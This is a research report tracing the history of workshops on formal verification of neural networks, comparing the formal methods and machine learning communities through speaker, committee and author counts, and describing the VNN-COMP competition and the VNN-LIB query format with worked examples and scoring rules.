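In their abstract for ICML's *2nd Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, the organisers promised eight invited speakers, up from six the year before. They kept the contributed talks, posters and panel, and added remote participation by Zoom. They mentioned "the success of last year" without saying what it consisted of, and gave no attendance figure for either year. By comparison, the organisers of an ICML workshop on generative AI and law reported in their 2024 abstract that more than 400 people had attended their 2023 meeting in person.

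ICML's *Afternoon Poster Session* lists 11 papers for 2023, and the day's total was higher because there was also a morning session. Four of the 11 are clearly about proving properties of networks or training networks for such proofs. One, by Debangshu Banerjee, Avaljot Singh and Gagandeep Singh, is about interpreting robustness proofs that a verifier has found. Another connects certified training with ordinary adversarial training.

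The remaining seven are more loosely related. Their subjects include a one-pixel attack on image classifiers, molecule sampling and a way to estimate robustness without proving it. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of MIT presented work on meaning in language models, a subject absent from the 2022 programme. Half a day's posters are too few to establish a trend, although later workshops moved in the same direction.

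### The proposal for NeurIPS 2024

The organisers chose NeurIPS in Vancouver in December 2024 for the third edition. They changed the name from the Workshop on Formal Verification *of* Machine Learning to the Workshop on Formal Verification *and* Machine Learning. This widened the scope to include the use of machine learning to verify ordinary software, which SAIV also covered that year.

The organisers explained the change in WFVML (2024), an unofficial copy of the proposal's web page. They described two groups working where machine learning and formal methods meet. One verifies machine learning systems, and the other uses machine learning to verify classical software. The organisers wrote that contact between the groups had been limited because they had "different target audiences and, thus, conferences of choice". They said they wanted to close the gap between the formal verification and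 machine learning communities.

The organisers' explanation and their aim describe two different gaps. Someone who verifies networks and publishes at CAV and someone who trains certifiable networks and publishes at ICML belong to the same group in the explanation but to opposite communities in the aim. The remark about conferences comes from the explanation, so it is evidence of a split between two research subjects more than between two communities. Still, the organisers clearly believed that researchers who ought to be talking to one another were not, because of where they published. VNN19's organisers had said something similar in 2019.

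The listed topics included formal verification and certified training, machine learning techniques for formal verification, new applications such as generative AI and cybersecurity, and benchmarks for both directions of work. The organisers planned to invite speakers from machine learning, formal methods, programming languages and security. They set the paper deadline for 29 August, several weeks after NeurIPS was due to announce its decisions.

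Salim, Han and colleagues (2024) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* that they had received 204 proposals and accepted 56, or 27%. WFVML is not among the 56. They gave no reasons for individual decisions and named only the accepted workshops, so the announcement does not establish that WFVML's organisers submitted their proposal, though the organisers' detailed dates suggest that they did.

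Salim and colleagues did publish their general method for choosing workshops. They recruited 189 reviewers, who gave almost every proposal at least two reviews and judged both its scientific merit and its broader impact. The chairs also wanted a balance between research areas and between theory and applications, and some coverage of both mainstream and emerging topics. Some areas were more competitive than others, and the chairs turned down strong proposals on large language models because there were so many. *NeurIPS 2024 Call for Post-Conference Workshops* (Han, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) had asked for topics "relevant to an appreciable fraction of the NeurIPS community" and for some form of community building.

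The nearest thing to a verification workshop at NeurIPS seems to have been *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning*, held on 9 December 2022, five months after the first WFVML. Its six organisers included Kolter and Huan Zhang, who had organised WFVML, and Linyi Li and Bo Li, who had co-written the *SoK* survey of certified robustness. In their abstract, the organisers aimed to connect researchers in security, privacy, fairness, ethics, game theory and machine learning. They didn't mention formal methods, so verification was at most one part of the workshop, even though some of its organisers knew the subject well.

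The NeurIPS workshop lists for 2024 and 2026 include no dedicated workshop on neural network verification. Neither does the list for the Mexico City half of the 2025 conference, where the closest match is a workshop on safe robots (NeurIPS, 2025). ICML's lists for 2026 and for the Saturday of ICML 2024 also include none. It is still unclear whether the San Diego half of NeurIPS 2025, ICML 2025 or the Friday of ICML 2024 had one.

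### From verifying networks to checking what they write

Verification returned to a large machine learning conference under another name and with different organisers. VerifAI: AI Verification in the Wild met at ICLR in Singapore on 27 April 2025, and VerifAI-2 followed at ICLR on 26 April 2026. In VerifAI (2025), the organisers described their subject as the intersection of generative AI and verification. They wrote that theorem provers, satisfiability solvers and similar tools give reliable answers in software and mathematics but are hard to scale, while language models scale well but do not guarantee correctness.

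In the work VerifAI's organisers described, "verification" came to mean checking a network's output instead of the network itself. A language model writes a program or a mathematical proof, and a separate tool checks it. The model can be wrong most of the time and still be useful, because the checker rejects the failures, and this doesn't require proving anything about the network. If a model has a one in ten chance of writing a correct proof on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one correct proof in fifty attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%.

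The two communities may find it easier to work together on verifying programs that models write than on proofs about networks. Formal methods researchers can use their existing provers without scaling them to networks with millions of ReLUs. Machine learning researchers are free to train the most capable model they can, whereas certified training usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The two groups still need a specification, and a model that writes both the program and its specification could get both wrong in the same way.

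It is hard to say exactly how many VerifAI papers were still about proving properties of networks, because ICLR's *VerifAI* lists 27 groups of authors for 2025 and ICLR's *VerifAI-2* (2026) lists 33, both without paper titles. As a rough check, six of the 27 groups and four of the 33 include at least one person who had organised, spoken at or presented a paper at WFVML, as far as its records name them. This check can err in both directions, since researchers who once verified networks may have presented work on language models, and others with no link to WFVML may have presented papers on networks.

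The organisers' 2025 overview is stronger evidence. It lists software development and mathematics as the areas where formal tools have succeeded, and does not mention robustness or any other property of a neural network. The six invited speakers that year worked mainly on programs and language models. Proofs about networks were probably a small minority at both meetings. An unofficial copy of the second VerifAI's home page lists the older Workshop on Formal Verification and Machine Learning among related venues, under the title from the 2024 proposal.

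NeurIPS has moved in the same direction. NeurIPS (2026) lists 102 workshops, which meet between 11 and 13 December. The closest to this subject are "AI for Verifiable Coding" and "Who Verifies the Agents?". Judging by their titles, the first is about programs that AI systems write and the second is about the reliability of systems that act on a user's behalf.

AAAI, which had hosted VNN19, came closer to the old aim of joining the communities. Its conference in Singapore in January 2026 included a lab on the competition for verifiers and a one-day Workshop on Post-AI Formal Methods. In *P-AI-FM @ AAAI-26*, a notice on the news page of the University of Amsterdam's logic institute (ILLC), the workshop's organisers said they wanted to bring together "the communities of Formal Methods and Artificial Intelligence". They listed symbolic reasoning, verification and trustworthy AI as subjects, which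 are broad enough to include work on neural networks, code or other topics.

The AAAI workshop's submission rules resembled SAIV's. Researchers could submit any paper they had sent to the main AAAI conference, whether or not AAAI had accepted it, and a second track took short papers, including work already published. Like SAIV's track for FLoC papers that summer, these rules mainly suited people already going to the host conference.

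### Applying again every year

Organisers of workshops at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR must submit a new proposal each year, even if the workshop has run before, and new chairs compare it with the other submissions. NeurIPS received 204 proposals in 2024 and 477 in 2026, when it accepted about 21%. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) reports 247 proposals for 44 places, an acceptance rate of 18%. ICLR had a higher rate in 2025, about 33%, with 122 proposals for 40 places.

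Even a strong workshop is unlikely to be accepted every year for long. If a team had a 70% chance each year, about three times the usual rate, and the decisions were independent, its chance of running three years in a row would be 34% (0.7³). Its chance of running nine in a row, the number SAIV's organisers count for their own series, would be 4%. Real decisions are not independent, since organisers can cite a successful workshop when they next apply.

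A good record doesn't always help a group repeat a workshop, though. Neu and Paquette wrote that when a group applied to do so, they considered giving a new group the chance to run one on the same topic instead, and that the answer varied. They made the final choice without outside reviewers, from a shortlist of about 70 proposals that they thought would all have made great workshops. Eight of the 44 workshops they accepted have "second" or "third" in their titles, so repeats can still be accepted.

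Some rules also restrict who can apply. ICLR (2025) reported that its chairs tried to avoid heavy overlap in organisers and speakers between workshops, which is harder to avoid in a young field with few senior people. In 2026 NeurIPS limited workshops to eight organisers, so WFVML's teams of nine and ten would both have been too large. A team with a few senior researchers and some students from each of two communities quickly reaches eight people.

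Annual selection makes a workshop series fragile, but a series can continue under it, and WFVML's history could have gone differently. New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning, a workshop on a related subject, met at ICML in 2022 and 2023, as WFVML did. Its organisers also applied to NeurIPS for 2024, and it is on the list of 56.

Like the machine learning conferences, CAV chose its 2024 workshops by proposal, and the workshop chair reviewed the proposals with the programme chairs and members of the steering committee. SAIV and its predecessor FoMLAS therefore had no permanent place there either, but one of them met alongside CAV every summer from 2019 to 2026. Over those years they built up things a new committee would hesitate to drop, such as a competition, a numbered series and, from 2022, a published volume.

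CAV's schedule also gave workshop organisers more notice than those of NeurIPS and ICML. CAV promised organisers an answer by 18 December 2023 for workshops in late July 2024, seven months ahead. NeurIPS planned to tell its 2024 organisers on 12 July about a meeting in mid-December, five months ahead, and ICML announced its 2026 list about three months before the workshops. A doctoral student finishing a verification paper in the autumn can reasonably plan on a summer meeting alongside CAV, but has to wait until the spring or summer to learn whether a machine learning conference will hold a workshop on the subject.

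## Who spoke and published at each venue

The counts below cover people named in workshop programmes, committee lists and tables of contents, sorted by home community. They leave out audiences, so they miss any machine learning researcher who went to FoMLAS only to listen.

The home community rule classifies people by where they published, which can differ from what they worked on. A biography of Huan Zhang on the website of the research group AISecure, written while he was a postdoctoral researcher under Zico Kolter, describes him as developing formal verification methods for machine learning. By subject he is as much a verification researcher as Guy Katz, but his papers had appeared mainly at machine learning conferences, so he counts under machine learning. Corina Păsăreanu is easier to classify. RV's *Keynote Speakers* lists model checking and symbolic execution first among her interests,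 and she counts under formal methods.

Some people are hard to assign to one field. Programming languages researchers count here as formal methods researchers because they analyse programs and often publish at CAV as well as at their own conferences. Taylor Johnson's group also counts as formal methods, although its work extends into control. Students with few publications are classified with their research group. Researchers in planning, knowledge representation and other branches of AI outside machine learning share a separate column with people whose records are too mixed to classify. Two careful people would classify several of the names differently.

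### WFVML and FoMLAS in the summer of 2022

The fairest comparison is between WFVML in Baltimore on 22 July 2022 and FoMLAS in Haifa, which began nine days later. Both covered the same subject and had a full programme. ICML lists nine organisers for WFVML but no separate committee, so the comparison has to use the organisers instead.

| Role | Formal methods | Machine learning | Control, robotics, security | Other AI or unclear |
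|---|---|---|---|---|
| WFVML invited speakers (6) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| WFVML organisers (9) | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| FoMLAS invited speakers (3) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FoMLAS chairs (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FoMLAS committee (15) | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The people who ran each workshop came mostly from its host conference's research community. WFVML had two organisers from formal methods, Clark Barrett and Martin Vechev. Vechev, of ETH Zurich, had earlier worked on programming languages. Only one FoMLAS committee member, Yuhao Zhang of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had published mainly at machine learning conferences, and his supervisors worked on programming languages.

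Only one of the six invited speakers at WFVML, M. Pawan Kumar, came from machine learning, although the workshop was at a machine learning conference. VMCAI School's *Neural Network Verification* describes his research as optimisation for computer vision and machine learning. Gagandeep Singh came from formal methods. Anton Dahbura and Suman Jana work on security, Somayeh Sojoudi on control and optimisation, and Changliu Liu on robotics.

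Organisers choose invited speakers partly for variety. WFVML's organisers advertised their six speakers as having "diverse research and demographic backgrounds", which helps a proposal in a competitive selection. The speaker row is therefore weak evidence of who worked in the field. The organiser and committee rows are better evidence, because those people had to run the workshop or read papers.

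The FoMLAS speaker row covers only two invited talks, too few to show much. Jana gave one, and Mark Müller and Christopher Brix shared the other, on that year's VNN-COMP results. Müller counts as a machine learning researcher because of papers such as one on branch and bound at ICLR, listed by ETH SRI Lab (2022), although he was working in Vechev's group. Brix was a student whose early papers don't fit either community well.

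### Seven papers in one direction, one or two in the other

Contributed papers are better evidence than invitations, because the authors decided to send them. Of the 23 papers on ICML's schedule for WFVML, seven came from established formal methods groups:

- Barrett and Păsăreanu, with Haoze Wu and others, on robustness to realistic changes in the input, such as different weather in a photograph;
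- Alessio Lomuscio's group at Imperial College London, on networks designed to be easy to verify;
- Taylor Johnson's group, with two papers, one on repairing unsafe networks and one on networks defined by differential equations;
- Stanley Bak and Dung Tran, on the aircraft collision-avoidance system;
- Carsten Sinz and colleagues, on tighter interval bounds;
- Serge Durand and Augustin Lemesle of CEA List, a French public research institute, on how to split the set of inputs.

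A paper by Yuning Wang and He Zhu on verified programs for reinforcement learning would be an eighth if Zhu's work on programming languages were counted by the same standard as Singh's. About ten of the other papers came from machine learning groups and four from control and robotics. One more, on benchmarks for computer systems that contain neural networks, combined several fields.

Formal methods groups wrote seven of the papers at WFVML, a machine learning workshop, or about 30%. None of the seven was among the six contributed talks. All were posters, which reach fewer people. If the organisers had chosen the talks at random, the chance of this would have been roughly 8%. It could easily be luck or the result of who could travel to Baltimore, and one of the organisers, Barrett, was himself a formal methods researcher.

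The count for FoMLAS is less complete because its list of 17 contributed talks mostly names only the presenters. Full author lists exist only for the eight papers in the proceedings, for which Isac and colleagues name 29 different authors. Two of them had mainly machine learning records. Klas Leino, first author of a paper on networks that correct their own outputs, had published on certified robustness at ICML and NeurIPS. Edoardo Manino, the less certain case, co-authored a paper on compressing networks without changing their answers and had published at NeurIPS on classification with crowdsourced labels. One or two of the eight papers therefore had a machine learning author. None came from a machine learning group alone, since Leino's co-authors included Păsăreanu and Manino's included the software verification researcher Lucas Cordeiro, whereas at WFVML whole teams from formal methods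 had submitted work of their own.

FoMLAS also drew most of its talks from a few groups. Katz's students and collaborators presented five of the 17 talks, Ekaterina Komendantskaya's four, and Păsăreanu's three, so the groups of one chair and two committee members gave twelve talks (71%). Few other people submitted, and the committee accepted every submission, so favouritism cannot explain this. The location probably helped, since Katz works in Jerusalem and his students could reach Haifa by train or car. At WFVML, Johnson has two papers and no other senior author has more than one.

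The 17 FoMLAS talks were concentrated in a few groups, so they are a weaker sample of the formal methods community. One more group of either kind would have noticeably changed the proportions.

### People on both programmes

Seven people were listed at both workshops that summer. Jana gave an invited talk called "Efficient Neural Network Verification using Branch and Bound" at WFVML in Baltimore, and one with the same title at FoMLAS in Haifa ten days later, on 1 August. He also sat on the FoMLAS committee. Singh spoke at WFVML on reusing parts of one proof in another and reviewed papers for FoMLAS. Barrett was an organiser of WFVML, had a paper there, and sat on the FoMLAS committee. Păsăreanu, Lomuscio and Tran each had a paper at WFVML and sat on the FoMLAS committee. Wu had a paper at WFVML and gave a talk at FoMLAS.

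Six of the seven people on both lists came from formal methods, and Jana came from security. None came from machine learning, which is the clearest sign in the 2022 records that people mostly crossed from formal methods to machine learning.

Bak, Liu and Johnson were also connected with both workshops. They took part in WFVML and are listed in the FoMLAS preface among the organisers of the competition whose results Müller and Brix presented. The records of the competition session, where one would expect machine learning speakers, probably omit a few of them. According to the abstract in FLoC's *FoMLAS on Sunday, July 31st* (2022), the presenters planned to have successful entrants explain their methods, but the entrants are not named. Zhang led the team that won in 2021 and 2022, so he or a colleague may well have spoken to the FoMLAS audience.

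The table covers more years and lists the people whose names recur most clearly, leaving out students and co-authors who appear only through a larger group. "Formal methods side" means events that formal methods researchers led, including VNN19, although an AI society hosted it.

| Person | Home | Formal methods side | Machine learning side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark Barrett | formal methods | VNN19 cochair; FoMLAS 2022 and SAIV 2024 committees | WFVML 2022 organiser and author |
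| Alessio Lomuscio | formal methods | VNN19 cochair; FoMLAS 2022 and SAIV 2024 committees; WOLVERINE 2023 keynote | WFVML 2022 author |
| Corina Păsăreanu | formal methods | FoMLAS 2022 committee and author; SAIV 2024 committee | WFVML 2022 author |
| Gagandeep Singh | formal methods | FoMLAS 2022 and SAIV 2024 committees | WFVML 2022 speaker; WFVML 2023 and VerifAI-2 author |
| Haoze Wu | formal methods | VNN19 author; FoMLAS 2022 presenter; SAIV 2024 committee | WFVML 2022 and VerifAI-2 author |
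| Dana Drachsler Cohen | formal methods | WOLVERINE 2022 speaker; SAIV 2024 committee | WFVML 2023 author |
| Armando Solar-Lezama | formal methods | SAIV 2026 keynote | VerifAI-2 organiser |
| Suman Jana | security | VNN19 and FoMLAS 2022 speaker; FoMLAS 2022 and SAIV 2024 committees | WFVML 2022 speaker |
| Changliu Liu | robotics | VNN19 author; VNN20 organiser | WFVML 2022 speaker; WFVML 2023 author |
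| Huan Zhang | machine learning | VNN19 author | WFVML 2022 organiser and author |
| Krishnamurthy Dvijotham | machine learning | VNN19 speaker | WFVML 2022 and 2023 author |
| Kaidi Xu | machine learning | SAIV 2024 committee | WFVML 2022 organiser |
| Mark Müller | machine learning | FoMLAS 2022 speaker | WFVML 2023 author |

Each of the four machine learning researchers appeared at one event on the formal methods side. Two of them appeared at VNN19, before the series settled at CAV.

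### Invited speakers from 2018 to 2026

Invited speakers show whom organisers thought worth hearing, but they are a poor measure of who worked in a field. The counts below leave out WFVML and FoMLAS in 2022, which appear above.

| Event | Formal methods | Machine learning | Control, robotics, security | Other AI or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit 2018, panel only (5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| VNN19 (2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
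| VNN20 (2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| WOLVERINE 2021 (6) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| WOLVERINE 2022 (4) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| WOLVERINE 2023 (5) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VerifAI 2025 (6) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| SAIV 2025 (6) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| VerifAI-2 2026 (5) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| SAIV 2026 (5) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

WFVML 2023 and SAIV 2024 are missing because their organisers' pages do not list the invited speakers. For WFVML 2023, ICML gives only the number of invited speakers.

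FLoC's *SoMLMFM on Friday, July 13th* (2018), the programme of the Oxford summit, includes talk abstracts but names only the five people on the closing panel. Chris Holmes, a statistician at Oxford, is the closest of the five to machine learning. The moderator, Francesca Rossi, and the panellists Adnan Darwiche and Stuart Russell had made their careers in other parts of AI, though Russell has also published at machine learning conferences and could be counted as a machine learning researcher. Vasu Singh managed software safety at NVIDIA. One of the twelve talk abstracts mentions collaboration between the formal methods and machine learning communities.

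Machine learning work had a real place on the programme at VNN19 in 2019. According to AAAI's *Verification of Neural Networks (VNN19)* (2019), Jana's invited talk was on certified training, which means training networks to be verifiably robust. The other invited speaker, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, is another borderline case because he was working on verification at DeepMind but had also published on control and power systems. Three of the 18 contributed papers had clear machine learning authors. One of these, by Huan Zhang, Pengchuan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh, was on bounding how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. Three years later, Huan Zhang and Hsieh helped organise WFVML with Barrett, who had also been on the VNN19 programme. The programme doesn't show whether they got to know one another there.

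The organisers of VNN20 seem to have invited one speaker from formal methods and one from machine learning. According to their VNN biographies, Pavithra Prabhakar works on the formal analysis of systems that combine software with physical processes, and Bo Li had won best paper awards at machine learning and security conferences. Li's talk was about certifying a network together with a component that reasons from domain knowledge. She counts here as a machine learning researcher, though it would be equally reasonable to call her a security researcher.

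WOLVERINE's record is more surprising, because its organisers explicitly welcomed machine learning researchers. Over three years, eleven of its fifteen invited speakers came from formal methods and four from other branches of AI. The 2021 keynote speaker was Sheila McIlraith, who works on knowledge representation and planning (Lukina, Avni and colleagues, 2021). Matthijs Spaan, a researcher in planning and reinforcement learning, and Ofra Amir, who studies how people understand AI systems, led tables that year. WOLVERINE (2022) named Ann Nowé, who has worked mainly on reinforcement learning in groups of agents, as keynote speaker. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning, so sorting speakers by subject would count Spaan and Nowé as machine learning researchers, making two of the fifteen, with none in 2023.

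Head counts are rare for these meetings, but WOLVERINE's *Workshop on Open Problems in Learning and Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reports roughly 30 participants in each of its two sessions. Lomuscio gave the keynote. The four round-table hosts all came from formal methods, and their subjects included program synthesis and "shielding", in which a verified monitor blocks a learning system's unsafe actions. Nobody recorded the fields of the other 25 or so people. If they were divided like the speakers, hardly anyone there came from machine learning, but an audience of students can differ a great deal from the speakers.

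SAIV's speakers were more varied. Giacobbe and Lukina list six for 2025. Andreea Costea, Guillermo Perez, Masaki Waga and Luca Arnaboldi count as formal methods researchers, although Arnaboldi's early work was partly in security. Eleonora Giunchiglia of Imperial College London had published mainly in machine learning, on building logical requirements into networks. Nora Ammann came from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British public research funder, and doesn't fit any community of authors.

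The SAIV 2026 call on DMANET listed Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT as keynote speaker, with Lars Lindemann from control, Đorđe Žikelić from formal methods, and Sara Magliacane and Lenka Tětková from machine learning. Magliacane works on causality. Tětková (2026), in *announcement SAIV 2026*, describes her subject as interpreting, probing and steering latent spaces, the internal representations that a network computes between input and output. Neither works mainly on certified training, so SAIV was reaching a different part of machine learning from the one that had worked on its mathematical problem since 2017.

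### Committees and authors changed less than the speakers

The number of machine learning speakers rose by only three people, from none of fifteen at WOLVERINE to three of eleven at SAIV in 2025 and 2026. The other records from the formal methods side changed much less.

SAIV's 2024 committee had 37 members, more than twice as many as the FoMLAS committee of 2022. By the same rule, 31 came from formal methods, four from machine learning, one from security and one from another part of AI. Machine learning's share rose from 7% to 11%, but would have been 8% with one fewer machine learning member. Two of the four were Kaidi Xu, who had helped to organise WFVML, and Linyi Li, who had co-written the *SoK* survey of certified robustness. SAIV's organisers were therefore recruiting reviewers from a relevant part of machine learning. All seven chairs came from formal methods.

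FoMLAS's *Author Index* (2023) lists 31 people across the six papers and the tutorial in that year's proceedings. Manino appears again, and Verena Rieser and Tanvi Dinkar, who work on language processing, co-wrote a paper on benchmarks for verifying text classifiers. If language processing counts as machine learning, three of the 31 authors work in machine learning, compared with two of 29 the year before.

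The 11 papers on ICML's list of afternoon posters for WFVML 2023 include none from the formal methods groups that sent seven papers in 2022, though those groups may have had posters in the morning session. Four of the 11 came from groups led by programming languages researchers: Singh at Illinois, Vechev at ETH Zurich, Drachsler Cohen at the Technion and Martin Rinard at MIT. Formal methods groups had a similar share of the papers in both years, 30% in 2022 and 36% on the 2023 list, but the 2023 groups came from a different part of the field.

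At VerifAI, too, most of the formal methods researchers came from programming languages, though the workshop had moved on from proofs about networks to checking what language models write. Speakers at the first meeting, in 2025, included Koushik Sen, known for automatic software testing, and machine learning researchers such as Kevin Ellis and Charlie Snell (VerifAI, 2025). ICLR lists five speakers for the second meeting, including Federico Mora Rocha, who works on automated reasoning. Singh co-wrote three of that meeting's 33 papers and Wu co-wrote one.

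### Which way people crossed

As far as the programmes show, more people crossed from formal methods to machine learning than the other way, but the 2022 papers alone do not settle it. If Johnson's two papers and the one by Bak and Tran count as control research rather than formal methods, formal methods groups wrote four of WFVML's 23 papers (17%). One or two of the eight FoMLAS papers (13% to 25%) had a machine learning author, so on that count the difference disappears.

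The mix of fields among people on both programmes depends less on how individuals are classified. If Tran were counted under control and Singh under machine learning, four of the seven would still be from formal methods and one from machine learning. A team made up entirely of formal methods researchers could also present a poster at ICML, while machine learning researchers published in the FoMLAS volume only with formal methods co-authors. This is probably because ICML offers a much larger audience, while a workshop volume offers machine learning researchers little.

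Machine learning researchers also spoke at formal methods venues, usually because they were invited to explain their subject. Kumar taught neural network verification at a 2019 winter school attached to VMCAI, a formal methods conference. In 2021, LiVe, the ETAPS workshop on learning in verification, invited Vechev and Matthew Mirman of ETH Zurich to speak on certified deep learning, including how to build provably robust networks. Formal methods audiences therefore heard about certified training at VNN19, LiVe and elsewhere, although the topic lists of FoMLAS and SAIV did not name it. These talks leave no record of whether attendees adopted the method.

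Solar-Lezama is the most prominent person to appear on both the machine learning and formal methods sides in a single year. He helped to organise VerifAI-2 at ICLR in April 2026, and SAIV announced him as its keynote speaker for July. He is known for program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a specification, and this report counts programming languages researchers as formal methods researchers. He was already active at machine learning conferences in 2022, when ICML lists him as an organiser of a workshop on general reasoning systems in Baltimore on 22 July, the day of the first WFVML. His presence on both sides therefore should not be credited to the verification workshops.

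## Shared formats and the competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) grew out of the workshops and is their most concrete result. Its organisers have published rules, benchmarks and scores, which help show whether the two communities went on to test their tools on the same problems. Workshop programmes and committee lists record only who met.

### From a workshop session to a required format

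By the end of VNN19, in March 2019, participants had started collecting benchmarks in a standard format. On 15 April Clark Barrett, a co-chair of the meeting, opened a mailing list called vnn-list. By February 2026 its members had started only 27 threads, but these included a call for every edition of the competition.

Taylor Johnson sent the first call for the competition in February 2020, and the organisers set aside 25 minutes of VNN20's two-hour live session that July to discuss the results. They did not rank the tools. Alessio Lomuscio's group at Imperial College London, SAIL, called the competition friendly and said its main goal was to standardise and share benchmarks. The group entered two verifiers and supplied three networks as shared test cases.

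Since 2021 the organisers have required two formats. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which came from machine learning practice, stores a trained network in a form that many machine learning frameworks can read. VNN-LIB, which came from formal methods, states the property to check in a notation derived from SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers.

The developers of VNN-LIB described it in a paper only later, at FoMLAS in 2023. In *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) noted that the competition was already using a preliminary version. They modelled VNN-LIB on SMT-LIB and similar collections in automated reasoning because these collections and their competitions had helped their fields progress. They also presented CoCoNet, a graphical tool for building or converting networks and attaching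 properties, so that people outside verification would not have to learn VNN-LIB in detail.

Demarchi and colleagues left residual networks, in which some layers add earlier values back in, to a future version of the standard, although the 2022 competition had already included them as image classifiers.

### Writing a property as a query

Take the toy network from the background section, with two inputs between −1 and 1, and the property that its output never exceeds 3. An ONNX file holds the network. The VNN-LIB file holds everything else:

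```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))

(assert (>= Y_0 3.0))
```

Numbering starts at zero, so `X_0` and `X_1` are the two inputs and `Y_0` is the output. Each `assert` line adds a condition, with the comparison sign before the two terms it compares.

The last line reverses the property to be proved, that the output stays at or below 3, because the file describes a counterexample, as Reluplex's constraints did. The verifier returns "satisfiable", or *sat*, if it finds an input that meets all the conditions. If it proves that no such input exists, it returns "unsatisfiable", or *unsat*, and the property holds for every permitted input.

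The toy network's largest output is 2, so the answer here is unsat. With 1.5 in the last line it would be sat.

A robustness query works the same way. For a picture of a handwritten digit, the file gives a small range for each pixel and asserts that at least one of the nine wrong digits scores as high as the right one. Unsat means no change within these ranges can make the network choose a wrong digit.

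### Version 2.0

VNN-LIB 1.0 was easy to read but loosely defined. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that it had no formal grammar, so developers had written incompatible variants. The 2023 description allowed two names for the same number. For example, in a grid with three columns, the entry in row 1 and column 2, counting from zero, could be `X_1-2` or `X_5`.

Version 1.0 also assumed one network with one input and one output, and people worked around this by altering the networks. One benchmark uses a network that predicts how to run a power grid. Its properties involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB could not express, so the proposers built the check into the network itself. Roy and colleagues object to a similar workaround, merging several networks into one file, because the verifier then examines a different file from the one people deploy.

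Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia asked vnn-list for comments on a new version on 31 July 2025, nine days after SAIV closed in Zagreb. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the finished document on 14 December. Queries now declare their networks explicitly. For the toy network the declaration is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
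  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
```

The assertions then refer to `X[0]`, `X[1]` and `Y[0]`. The new word `float32` indicates that the network works in 32-bit rounded arithmetic, which version 1.0 had no way to specify.

A query can also declare several networks, or the same one twice, to express properties that compare two runs. One such property is monotonicity, which means that raising an input never lowers the output. A counterexample to monotonicity is a pair of inputs, so the verifier has to reason about two copies of the network at once.

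A VNN-LIB query refers to an ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group has been writing one for part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues worked around the missing definition by listing what any network format must supply, such as its number types and the function each network computes, and defining VNN-LIB in terms of that list. They checked the definitions in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. Their definition of VNN-LIB is precise except where it depends on ONNX.

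### How a competition year runs

The organisers call for participants in February and settle the rules with them in the spring. Anyone can then propose a *benchmark*, a set of related problems. Each problem, or *instance*, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Proposers also supply a script that generates instances from a random seed, and teams fix their tools' settings before the final instances are public. The time limits in a benchmark should total at most six hours, though two of the 2026 benchmarks exceeded this.

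The teams that enter tools vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half the teams go into the regular track, and the organisers put any others with at least one vote into a separately scored extended track.

Teams submit their tools with scripts that install and run them automatically. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Teams can choose a machine with a graphics processor (GPU) or one with 64 ordinary processors and no GPU, so a method does not lose just because it suits cheaper hardware.

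A correct answer earns 10 points, whether the tool proved the property or found a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. Since 2025 there has been no bonus for speed. Nobody knows the right answer to most instances beforehand, so when tools disagree, any tool that reports a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it. If the input does violate the property, the tools that claimed a proof are wrong.

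The organisers then normalise the points, giving the best tool on each benchmark 100 and the others a proportional score. Suppose tool A answers 90 instances correctly and tool B answers 100 correctly and one wrongly. A has 900 points and B has 1,000 − 150 = 850. If A is the best tool on that benchmark, it scores 100 and B scores 850/900 × 100 = 94.4, although B solved more instances. Negative totals count as zero. The final score is the sum of the benchmark scores, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

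In the 2026 results for the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved 183 of 186 instances, but nnenum also gave one wrong answer. NeuralSAT scored 98.4 and nnenum scored 90.3.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Eight teams submitted tools in 2025 and one withdrew during the evaluation (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the competition had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. The table gives each tool's score in the regular track as a share of the maximum, which was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026.

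| Tool | Team | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and others | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| Vibecheck | Stony Brook | – | 94.9% |
| PyRAT | CEA List | 76.8% | 75.6% |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason | 89.4% | 71.9% |
| NNV | Vanderbilt | 49.8% | 47.9% |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | 61.7% | 44.0% |
| Bright | Kent | – | 41.7% |
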